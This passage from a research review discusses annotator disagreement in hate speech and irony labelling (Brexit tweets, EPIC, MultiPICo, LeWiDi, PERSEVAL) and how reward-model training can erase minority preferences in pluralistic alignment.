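In the 2020 study, the researchers knew too little about the annotators to tell whether the groups matched any real difference between people. For *Whose Opinions Matter?*, they chose the groups in advance. They drew 1,120 tweets from the days around the Brexit referendum of June 2016, using keywords about immigration, Islam and xenophobia. Six volunteers labelled every tweet for hate speech, aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotypes. The target group was three first- or second-generation immigrants of Muslim background, and the control group was three researchers of Western background with experience of linguistic annotation.

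For hate speech, kappa was 0.58 within the target group of immigrants, 0.43 within the control group, and 0.35 among all six annotators. For pairs from different groups, it was only 0.20 to 0.28. The real division had an average P-index of 0.14, and no other division exceeded 0.09, so a search without knowledge of the annotators' backgrounds would have found the right groups. Such a search would also have worked for aggressiveness and offensiveness, but not for stereotypes, where one control annotator agreed more with each of the immigrants than with either of the other two control annotators.

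The groups took completely opposite positions on 62 tweets, or 5.5%. In every case, the three immigrants said the tweet was hateful and the three researchers said it wasn't, so a majority vote would have been tied. One of these tweets described a refugee as a murdering, raping terrorist. The closest case to a reversal was a joke about boosting exports by deporting the politician Anna Soubry, which two researchers and none of the immigrants found hateful.

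This is the best evidence in the hate speech work that people's backgrounds can affect their labels. But the groups also differed in annotation experience, and the study can't separate the two. Each group had three people, so one unusual volunteer could also have made a large difference.

The researchers then trained models as before. The table gives F1 scores on a test set of 168 tweets.

| | Ordinary model | Control group's model | Target group's model | Either-model rule |
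|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.684 | 0.514 | 0.736 | 0.730 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.686 | 0.679 | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Offensiveness | 0.720 | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.793 |
| Stereotypes | 0.541 | 0.514 | 0.640 | 0.649 |

The target group's model scored higher than the control group's in every category, including stereotypes, where the preprint's text wrongly puts the control group's model ahead. However, the test set would have contained only about 16 hateful tweets, so two or three of them could change these scores noticeably.

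Akhtar and colleagues suggested that a platform could use the target group's model to "give voice" to the people under attack, or use the either-model rule to represent all perspectives equally. But the rule doesn't treat the groups equally, because a tweet is flagged whenever either group's model flags it, even if the other group's model doesn't. When one group flags nearly all the disputed tweets, as happened with hate speech, the rule mostly reproduces that group's judgements. That probably explains why the rule scored almost the same as the target group's model.

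The dataset later became one of four in the 2023 edition of the Learning With Disagreements competition.

### Irony in five varieties of English

The researchers also studied irony, a less political subject, with a larger pool of annotators. For *EPIC*, a collaboration between Turin and Amazon's Alexa team, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) collected 3,000 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and Twitter, drawn equally from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They hired 76 annotators from the same countries and excluded two who failed attention checks such as "please reply yes to this question". The other 74 judged about 200 replies each, and at least one annotator dissented on two thirds of the replies.

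The majority vote matched some annotators' labels better than others'. Annotators who identified as white had an average kappa of 0.493 with the majority, compared with 0.414 for those who identified as Asian. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the researchers examined six characteristics, so one result this strong could easily be due to chance. The gap between Irish and Indian annotators was slightly larger but not quite significant.

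Frenda and colleagues trained a BERT model for each of 11 groups: two genders, four generations and five nationalities. When tested on majority labels, the ordinary model scored an F1 of 0.681, while the group models ranged from 0.466 for Indian annotators to 0.620 for men. One would expect the group models to score lower if the groups really differ from the majority, but these models also had fewer training examples.

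Testing each model on its own group's labels is more informative. Nine of the 11 models scored lower on their own group's labels than on the majority's, and only those for British annotators and Generation Z scored higher. Noise may partly explain the lower scores, because each reply had about five labels spread over five countries, so a "national" label often reflected only one or two people's opinions. Still, a model that predicts the majority's labels better than its own group's has not captured much of that group's perspective.

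The researchers emphasised confidence instead. If a model gives a reply an 80% chance of being ironic and a 20% chance of not being, its confidence is the difference, 0.6. On the majority-labelled test set, seven of the 11 group models were more confident on average than the ordinary model. But more confident models weren't always more accurate. The Australian model was the most confident, at 0.748, and had one of the lowest F1 scores.

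### Weighting models by confidence

A follow-up paper, *Confidence-based Ensembling of Perspective-aware Models* (Casola, Lo and colleagues, 2023), combined the 11 models by adding up the confidence behind each answer. Suppose one model is 95% sure that a reply is ironic and two others are 60% sure that it isn't. A simple vote gives "not ironic" by two to one. Those probabilities give confidence scores of 0.9 for "ironic" and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for "not ironic", so the weighted answer is "ironic". Unlike the either-model rule, this method lets a confident model overrule the others whether its answer is "ironic" or "not ironic".

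Casola and colleagues also built a second set of 11 models from random groups of annotators to find out whether the demographic groups mattered, a comparison the hate speech work lacked. They repeated everything with three base models: BERT, the smaller DistilBERT, and RoBERTa. The table gives macro-averaged F1 on EPIC, averaged over ten runs.

| | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.603 | 0.602 | 0.649 |
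| Random groups, weighted by confidence | 0.573 | 0.591 | 0.616 |
| Demographic groups, simple vote | 0.612 | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| Demographic groups, weighted by confidence | 0.621 | 0.612 | 0.664 |

The weighted ensemble came first each time, but its lead over the ordinary model was smaller than the standard deviation across that model's runs. Most of that lead came from combining several models, and the weighting added less than 0.01.

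The lead over the random groups is larger. Casola and colleagues took it as evidence that demographic groups carry information, but much of the lead came from the random groups' models labelling too many replies as ironic. On the ironic replies alone, the two ensembles' F1 scores were almost the same with BERT (0.439 and 0.431) and DistilBERT (0.438 and 0.435), and differed clearly only with RoBERTa (0.505 and 0.475). On a hate speech dataset, the weighted ensemble scored 0.006 higher than the ordinary model with BERT and RoBERTa, and 0.002 lower with DistilBERT. These gains are small given that the ensemble requires training 11 models instead of one.

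### Nine languages

*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) extended EPIC to 18,778 exchanges in nine languages: Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The corpus covers 25 national varieties and has 94,342 labels from 506 annotators.

Casola and colleagues used the P-index to test which characteristics divided annotators, comparing each result with random groups of the same sizes. Age and student status were the most consistent, both raising the index by more than 10% over random groups in seven of the nine languages. The absolute differences were modest. Dividing the English annotators by generation gave an average of 0.25, against 0.21 for random groups, and dividing them by nationality gave 0.26 against 0.25. Most of the apparent polarization would therefore have appeared however the researchers grouped the annotators.

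They also looked for a link between the annotators' nationality and the origin of the texts. Indian exchanges that Indian annotators found ironic had a P-index of 0.50, the highest figure for any pairing in English. Austrian, German and Mexican annotators likewise had their highest figures on texts from their own countries, though the Austrians' lead was only 0.01. This was not true of the other English-speaking nationalities. When American annotators found an exchange ironic, for instance, the index was higher for British texts (0.43) than for American ones (0.39).

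The corpus can also show which annotators' sense of irony a language model matches most closely. The answers of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, correlated more strongly with those of younger annotators than older ones in seven of the eight languages reported, all except Hindi. The researchers then told another model, PolyLM, to answer as a member of a particular group. This helped in German and often in Spanish, but in English it lowered the F1 score on women's labels from 0.408 to 0.352. Both models are long out of date, so these results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current systems.

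### Finding viewpoints in the labels

If demographic groups differ so little, something other than demographics may divide the annotators. In *Mining Annotator Perspectives from Hate Speech Corpora*, Fell, Akhtar and Basile (2021) looked for shared perspectives in the labels themselves and found groups of annotators who were especially sensitive to xenophobia, Islamophobia or homophobia. These sensitivities are closer to the ordinary meaning of "viewpoint" than age or nationality is.

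Lo and Basile (2023), in *Hierarchical Clustering of Label-based Annotator Representations for Mining Perspectives*, tried something similar with EPIC's 74 annotators. Their first method calculated Krippendorff's alpha for every pair of annotators and put people who agreed into the same cluster, which produced five clusters. The second compressed each person's labels into a short list of numbers and grouped people whose numbers were close, which produced four.

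Lo and Basile then used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with the annotators' gender, generation and nationality. The index is 1 when two ways of grouping people are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance. It never exceeded 0.03 for gender or generation. For nationality, it was −0.007 with the first method and 0.104 with the second. Even so, combining models trained on the clusters outperformed the ordinary model.

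The clusters are uncertain. Each annotator saw about 200 of the 3,000 replies, so two annotators would typically share only about a dozen. Eighty-two pairs shared none, so Lo and Basile had to set their agreement to zero. In another 158 pairs, the annotators agreed on everything they shared, but there was too little data to calculate alpha. Poorly measured clusters wouldn't match demographics closely even if demographics mattered. The clusters may also reflect how readily annotators label a reply ironic as much as how they interpret it, since the share of replies labelled ironic ranged from 17% in one of the first method's clusters to 45% in another.

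Even with these reservations, the irony studies suggest that demographics are a poor stand-in for viewpoint. A group can differ from others on average, but its members can vary so much that membership barely helps predict any one person's label. Background mattered more in the Brexit study, where many of the tweets attacked one of the groups. Demographic data are still worth collecting because they show who took part and whose labels the majority vote tends to overrule. Casola and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch in *MultiPICo* and suggested that mined perspectives might help. Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas also took this approach in *Voices in a Crowd* (2024). They trained models without demographic data, grouped similar opinions into "voices", and checked the groups only afterwards.

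### From groups to individuals

Researchers can also avoid choosing groups by modelling each annotator separately. Frenda and colleagues surveyed 37 works and divided the modelling methods into five categories by what they model: the distribution of labels, disagreement between annotators, individual perspectives, people's beliefs, and people's biases. They placed the 2020 hate speech method under disagreement between annotators because it models two conflicting groups.

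The survey put a 2022 study by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran in the same category, although it models individuals. Their most successful design uses one shared network to process the text and a separate output to predict each annotator's label. The shared network learns from everyone's labels, so this needs far less computation than a full model for every annotator. The researchers took a majority vote only after making these predictions, and could use the spread of predictions to estimate uncertainty. But such a model has no output for someone who wasn't among the annotators. The personalised methods in the survey partly address this by using a person's earlier labels as an input, so a newcomer has to label some texts first.

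*Perspectives in Play* (2025) compared training on several viewpoints with traditional aggregation on hate speech, abusive language, irony and stance (whether a writer is for or against something). The multi-perspective models came closer to the distribution of human labels and had higher F1 scores. They were less confident on irony and stance, whereas most of EPIC's group models had been more confident than the ordinary one. Lower confidence can be appropriate when people disagree. If they split three to two on a reply, a model that gives either answer a 95% probability is wrong about how they would respond, even if it agrees with the majority.

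## Scoring models against people who disagree, and whose values language models learn

Researchers can score a model against the soft label, which is the distribution of annotators' answers, or against each annotator's own label, instead of the majority label.

### Three scores for one tweet

Three of the five annotators labelled the busload tweet hateful. Suppose one model gives it a 60% chance of being hateful and another gives it 95%. Both models predict "hateful", which matches the majority label, so both get full marks.

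The soft label for this tweet is 60% hateful and 40% not hateful. A common way to compare a prediction with it is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the answers that people actually chose. If *q* is the share of annotators who said "hateful" and *p* is the model's probability, then

cross-entropy = −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The 60% prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.67. The 95% prediction has a much worse cross-entropy of 1.23, because the second model gave only a 5% chance to an answer that two out of five people chose. A third model that gives the tweet a 40% chance of being hateful gets the majority label wrong, but its cross-entropy of 0.75 is still far better than the second model's.

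Cross-entropy scores are higher on datasets with more disagreement, however good the model is. A perfect prediction scores 0.67 on this tweet but 0 on one that everyone labelled the same way. Cross-entropy also gives different scores to errors of the same size. If 80% of annotators say "hateful", a prediction of 95% scores 0.64 and a prediction of 65% scores 0.55, although both are 15 points off. The Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the two distributions, is 0.30 in both cases and 0 for any perfect prediction.

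Neither measure accounts for who gave which answer. Suppose a model predicts a label for each of the five annotators and expects two dissenters, but picks two of the people who said "hateful". Its soft label is a perfect 60/40, even though four of its five individual predictions are wrong. A Brexit tweet on which three immigrants disagreed with three researchers also has the same soft label as one that split the six annotators evenly along other lines. Telling these cases apart requires scoring the model against each person's label.

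### Learning With Disagreements, 2023

Basile helped organise the 2023 and 2025 editions of Learning With Disagreements, a series of shared tasks that began in 2021. The 2023 edition, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), used four datasets about offensive or abusive language. Its main measure was cross-entropy, with F1 as extra information. About 30 teams submitted predictions.

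| Dataset | Texts | Annotators per text | Unanimous | Best cross-entropy | F1 of the same entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit, hate speech | 1,120 English tweets | 6 | 69% | 0.235 | 0.93 |
| ArMIS, sexism | 943 Arabic tweets | 3 | 65% | 0.469 (two tied) | 0.82–0.83 |
| ConvAbuse, abuse of chatbots | 4,050 English dialogues | 2–8 | 86% | 0.185 | 0.94 |
| MD-Agreement, offensiveness | 10,753 English tweets | 5 | 42% | 0.472 (three tied) | 0.85 |

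The best scores for ArMIS and MD-Agreement are almost equal, but the lowest possible score is lower for ArMIS, so the models did worse there. When one of three annotators dissents, as happened on 35% of the ArMIS tweets, even a perfect prediction scores 0.64. The lowest possible average for ArMIS was therefore about 0.22. In MD-Agreement, nearly 30% of the tweets split three to two and nearly 30% split four to one, so the lowest possible average was about 0.34. If the test tweets were typical, the best models were 0.25 above the minimum on ArMIS and 0.13 above it on MD-Agreement. ArMIS had less than a tenth as many tweets to learn from, and its three annotators were chosen to differ: a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman.

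The choice of measure also changed the rankings. A team from Queen Mary University of London came first on ArMIS by F1 but tied for 14th by cross-entropy. On the most contested items in the four datasets, the leading programs got the majority label wrong 46% of the time, little better than chance. One changed vote could have reversed many of those labels, and the organisers had settled ties at random, so F1 is a poor measure of a model's quality on such items.

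It is harder to say which methods worked, because none of the seven best teams published a paper. The top two trained their models directly on soft labels, but so did some of the lowest-ranked teams. A team from Heriot-Watt University predicted each annotator's labels separately, to keep minority views from being lost in an average, and ranked 20th overall. Cross-entropy did not measure whether the team matched labels to the right people, but that can't fully explain the low rank, because the team's F1 on the Brexit tweets was 0.56, well below the 0.84 for always choosing the more common label.

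### Predicting individuals, 2025

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the competition, which the organisers split into two tasks. In Task A, teams predicted soft labels, and in Task B, they predicted each annotator's answer. The organisers dropped cross-entropy as a metric because earlier research had found it counterintuitive.

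Two of the datasets had categories as labels. One was MultiPICo, the irony corpus in nine languages, and the other had 500 pairs of sentences that four annotators labelled for whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The organisers scored models on both by Manhattan distance in Task A and by the share of wrong labels in Task B.

The other two datasets used rating scales. Annotators rated about 7,000 replies for sarcasm from 1 to 6, and 500 pairs of questions for similarity from −5 to 5. A small error on a scale should count for less than a large one, so in Task A the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far along the scale. Moving all of it from 4 to 5 gives a distance of 1, while moving it from −5 to 5 gives 10. Task B used the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings as a share of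 the scale.

Fifteen teams took part. The table gives the Task B errors of the top three teams and of a baseline that always chose the most frequent answer.

| | Sarcasm | Irony (MultiPICo) | Question similarity | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent answer | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

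Opt-ICL, by Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi, won both tasks. They trained a language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement and then on each competition dataset. To predict a person's label, they filled the prompt with as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit. When they tested the system with parts removed, they found that the earlier labels improved results greatly on every dataset, while demographic information made almost no difference. The top three teams all built their soft labels for Task A from their predictions for individuals, which suggests that modelling people separately also helps to predict the overall split of labels.

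On the irony task, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of the individual labels wrong, against 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Some of this error is unavoidable, because people don't always agree with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites a finding that annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If people change their answers to yes-or-no questions that often, and each answer is an independent draw, even a model that always predicts a person's more usual answer will be wrong on 15% to 25% of labels. Nobody has measured this inconsistency for MultiPICo, but the room for improvement may be smaller than the error rates suggest.

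Errors were much lower on the question and sentence pairs. The same four people had labelled every pair in each dataset and explained their answers in writing, and all three leading teams gave their models these explanations. An explanation can give the answer away, so unless the test pairs came without explanations, these scores reflect reading comprehension as much as knowledge of a person's views.

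### People the model has not met

Every annotator in the 2025 test data had also appeared in the training data, but a deployed system will mostly be used by people who did not. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025), which Basile co-wrote, presents an evaluation designed for that situation. Lo and colleagues trained models on labels from one set of people, the annotators, and tested them on labels from another set, the users. A model might be given a user's demographic traits, a few of the user's earlier labels, or both. They calculated F1 over all the labels and also for each user, text and demographic trait, so that good results for people who labelled a lot would not hide poor results for the rest.

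One of their experiments tested whether a language model can label texts as a particular person would when told only about that person's background. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B with instructions such as "You are a person from Generation X", once for each of the person's traits, and took a majority vote of the answers. In a separate condition, they showed the models five of the person's earlier labels. The table gives F1 over all labels on four datasets: irony (EPIC), the Brexit tweets, a large hate speech corpus, and DICES, in which people judged the safety of chatbot conversations.

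| | Text only | Demographics | Earlier labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, irony | 0.529 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.547 |
| Llama, Brexit | 0.502 | 0.527 | 0.330 | 0.364 |
| Llama, hate speech | 0.593 | 0.515 | 0.626 | 0.637 |
| Llama, chatbot safety | 0.290 | 0.298 | 0.355 | 0.365 |
| Mixtral, irony | 0.487 | 0.507 | 0.553 | 0.554 |
| Mixtral, Brexit | 0.255 | 0.344 | 0.448 | 0.406 |
| Mixtral, hate speech | 0.648 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.634 |
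| Mixtral, chatbot safety | 0.232 | 0.256 | 0.306 | 0.303 |

Adding demographics lowered F1 in three of the eight comparisons, with a large drop for Llama on hate speech, although Lo and colleagues write that it consistently helps. Earlier labels were more useful than demographics in six of the eight. Once a model had the earlier labels, adding demographics changed F1 by about 0.01 or less, except on the Brexit tweets. That dataset has only six annotators, so its results come from very few test users. Both models are small and old by now, but the pattern matches Sorensen and Choi's finding that a person's past answers are more informative than demographics.

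People who often disagree with other annotators are also harder to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and compared the errors for each annotator with how often that annotator disagreed with others. They measured the squared error as a share of the squared range of the rating scale, which equals the error rate when both the labels and the predictions are yes or no. The error rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement, or two or three extra mistakes per hundred yes-or-no labels. The number of labels an annotator had provided made no significant difference.

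Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that current methods are biased towards people with popular opinions. That is a serious problem for perspectivists, who want models to represent the people whom a majority vote overrules. However, careless annotators may account for part of the effect, because the study relied on the datasets' creators to exclude them. The researchers also advise dataset builders who want high scores to write guidelines that increase agreement. This would probably raise scores, but perhaps by removing the differences of opinion that the models were supposed to learn.

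Such measurements also do not show how large a gap between annotators is acceptable. Xu and Jurgens found that in most fairness evaluations in this field, researchers report how well models predict different groups without setting a standard that the models should meet.

### The NLPerspectives workshops

Much of this research appears at NLPerspectives, the workshop that Basile founded with Gavin Abercrombie, Sara Tonelli, Verena Rieser and Alexandra Uma. Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues (2022) set out a plan to build a repository of datasets with each annotator's labels, starting from work begun for the manifesto. The plan appeared in the proceedings of the first meeting, held in June 2022, *1st Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP*. The workshop has met every year since, and Basile was still an organiser at the fifth edition, in Palma de Mallorca in May 2026. There Abercrombie presented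 a retrospective, *What is Truth in NLP?*, and Basile presented *A Measure of Systematic Disagreement*, according to the workshop's programme.

A partnership between the University of Turin and Amazon Science partly funded the 2026 NLPerspectives meeting (*5th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP*, 2026). A Turin–Amazon partnership on "multilingual personalization" also paid for PERSEVAL. Amazon sells voice assistants, so it has an obvious commercial use for models that adapt to each customer. This aim differs from protecting minorities, although the two can share methods.

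### How a reward model handles a split

Developers of language models also collect judgements from people who disagree. In a common method, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, *r*. The difference between two scores represents how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

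P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a well-fitted reward model will score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This modest gap preserves the 60/40 split, as a soft label does.

The minority's preference can disappear in the next step, when developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(0.41/β). If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, it will give A 60% of the time with β = 1, in line with the raters, and 98% of the time with β = 0.1 (odds of about 58 to 1). With no penalty, it will always give A. When the penalty is weak or absent, the 40% who preferred B rarely or never get it, even though the reward model estimated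 their share correctly.

Pooling preferences also hides which raters preferred which answer. The 60% could come from raters who all slightly preferred A, in which case almost nobody would mind always getting A. It could also come from two groups with firm and opposite preferences, and then two fifths of the users would always get an answer they dislike.

### Pluralistic alignment

Researchers who want to avoid this outcome often call their goal pluralistic alignment. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues described three forms of it. A model can present the range of reasonable answers in a single response, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give different answers in the same proportions as some population does. In our example, a model that adopts perspectives would answer each group differently. A model that matches the population's proportions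 would give answer A 60% of the time, but may give any one user the wrong answer.

Any of these requires data that keep each person's ratings separate. PRISM, a dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2024), links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their backgrounds and stated preferences. The participants rated answers during about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. In Basile's terms, these ratings are disaggregated labels for alignment.

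Basile has said less about alignment than these parallels might suggest. In their 2023 paper on the perspectivist turn, he and his co-authors asked whose opinion a model relies on, but they were writing about ground truth for predictive systems in general. The MultiPICo team, which included Basile, compared GPT-3.5's judgments of irony with those of different age groups. In PERSEVAL, he and his colleagues propose using their benchmark to evaluate how well large language models represent the variety of human perspectives. These papers deal with classifying texts, and none trains a reward model. Lowmanstone and colleagues, by contrast, describe perspectivist algorithms as "steerable" pluralistic models, Sorensen's term for models that can adopt a given perspective. They regard predicting annotators' labels as an early test of whether AI systems can model people's preferences.

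Two experiments give some idea of how far models can adapt to different people. In *PERSEVAL*, Lo and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on DICES, for which 123 people each judged 350 conversations. When tested on new people and new conversations, a model that saw only the text had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.340. Adding the raters' demographics raised this to 0.400, and using an identifier for each person along with a few of their labels raised it to 0.434. Including other people's labels for the test conversations in the training data helped about as much, raising the text-only model to 0.440, and personal information then added less than 0.02.

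Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans each rate how strongly 30 posts on X expressed each of 19 basic values, such as humility and tradition. Agreement between people was low, and agreement between people and an off-the-shelf GPT model was even lower. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model and adjusted its predictions to each person using a small number of that person's ratings. These predictions correlated with the person's own ratings 66% more strongly than other people's ratings did, and 28% more strongly than the consensus rating did. The second comparison is the better test because a consensus averages out other people's mistakes. However, both gains are relative to a low starting point, and the raters judged which values a post expresses, not how they wanted an AI system to behave.

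### Where personalisation stops

Many systems have to give everyone the same answer. A platform must either remove the busload tweet or leave it up for all its users. Modelling individuals can still help by making the choice of judges explicit. Xu and Jurgens describe a method called jury learning, which predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets the operator decide who sits on the jury. A platform could, for example, reserve half the seats for members of the group that a message targets. The jury still returns one verdict, and someone has to justify the choice of jurors.

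There are also views that a developer should not reproduce for anyone. In their ethics statement, Lo and colleagues repeat a point from Paula Fortuna and co-authors that learning how white supremacists see hate speech could be informative, but a system trained on their labels would hurt marginalised communities. They conclude that researchers must define which perspectives are warranted in real use. At least for deployed models, this departs from Basile's 2020 statement that all the annotators' opinions are correct. Similarly, whether an assistant helps someone build a weapon shouldn't depend on that user's tastes.

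Developers often set such limits in writing. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, models should serve what people value, but within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Raters who judge answers against such a document are doing prescriptive annotation, so recruiting a more varied group of raters would not by itself change the rules they apply.
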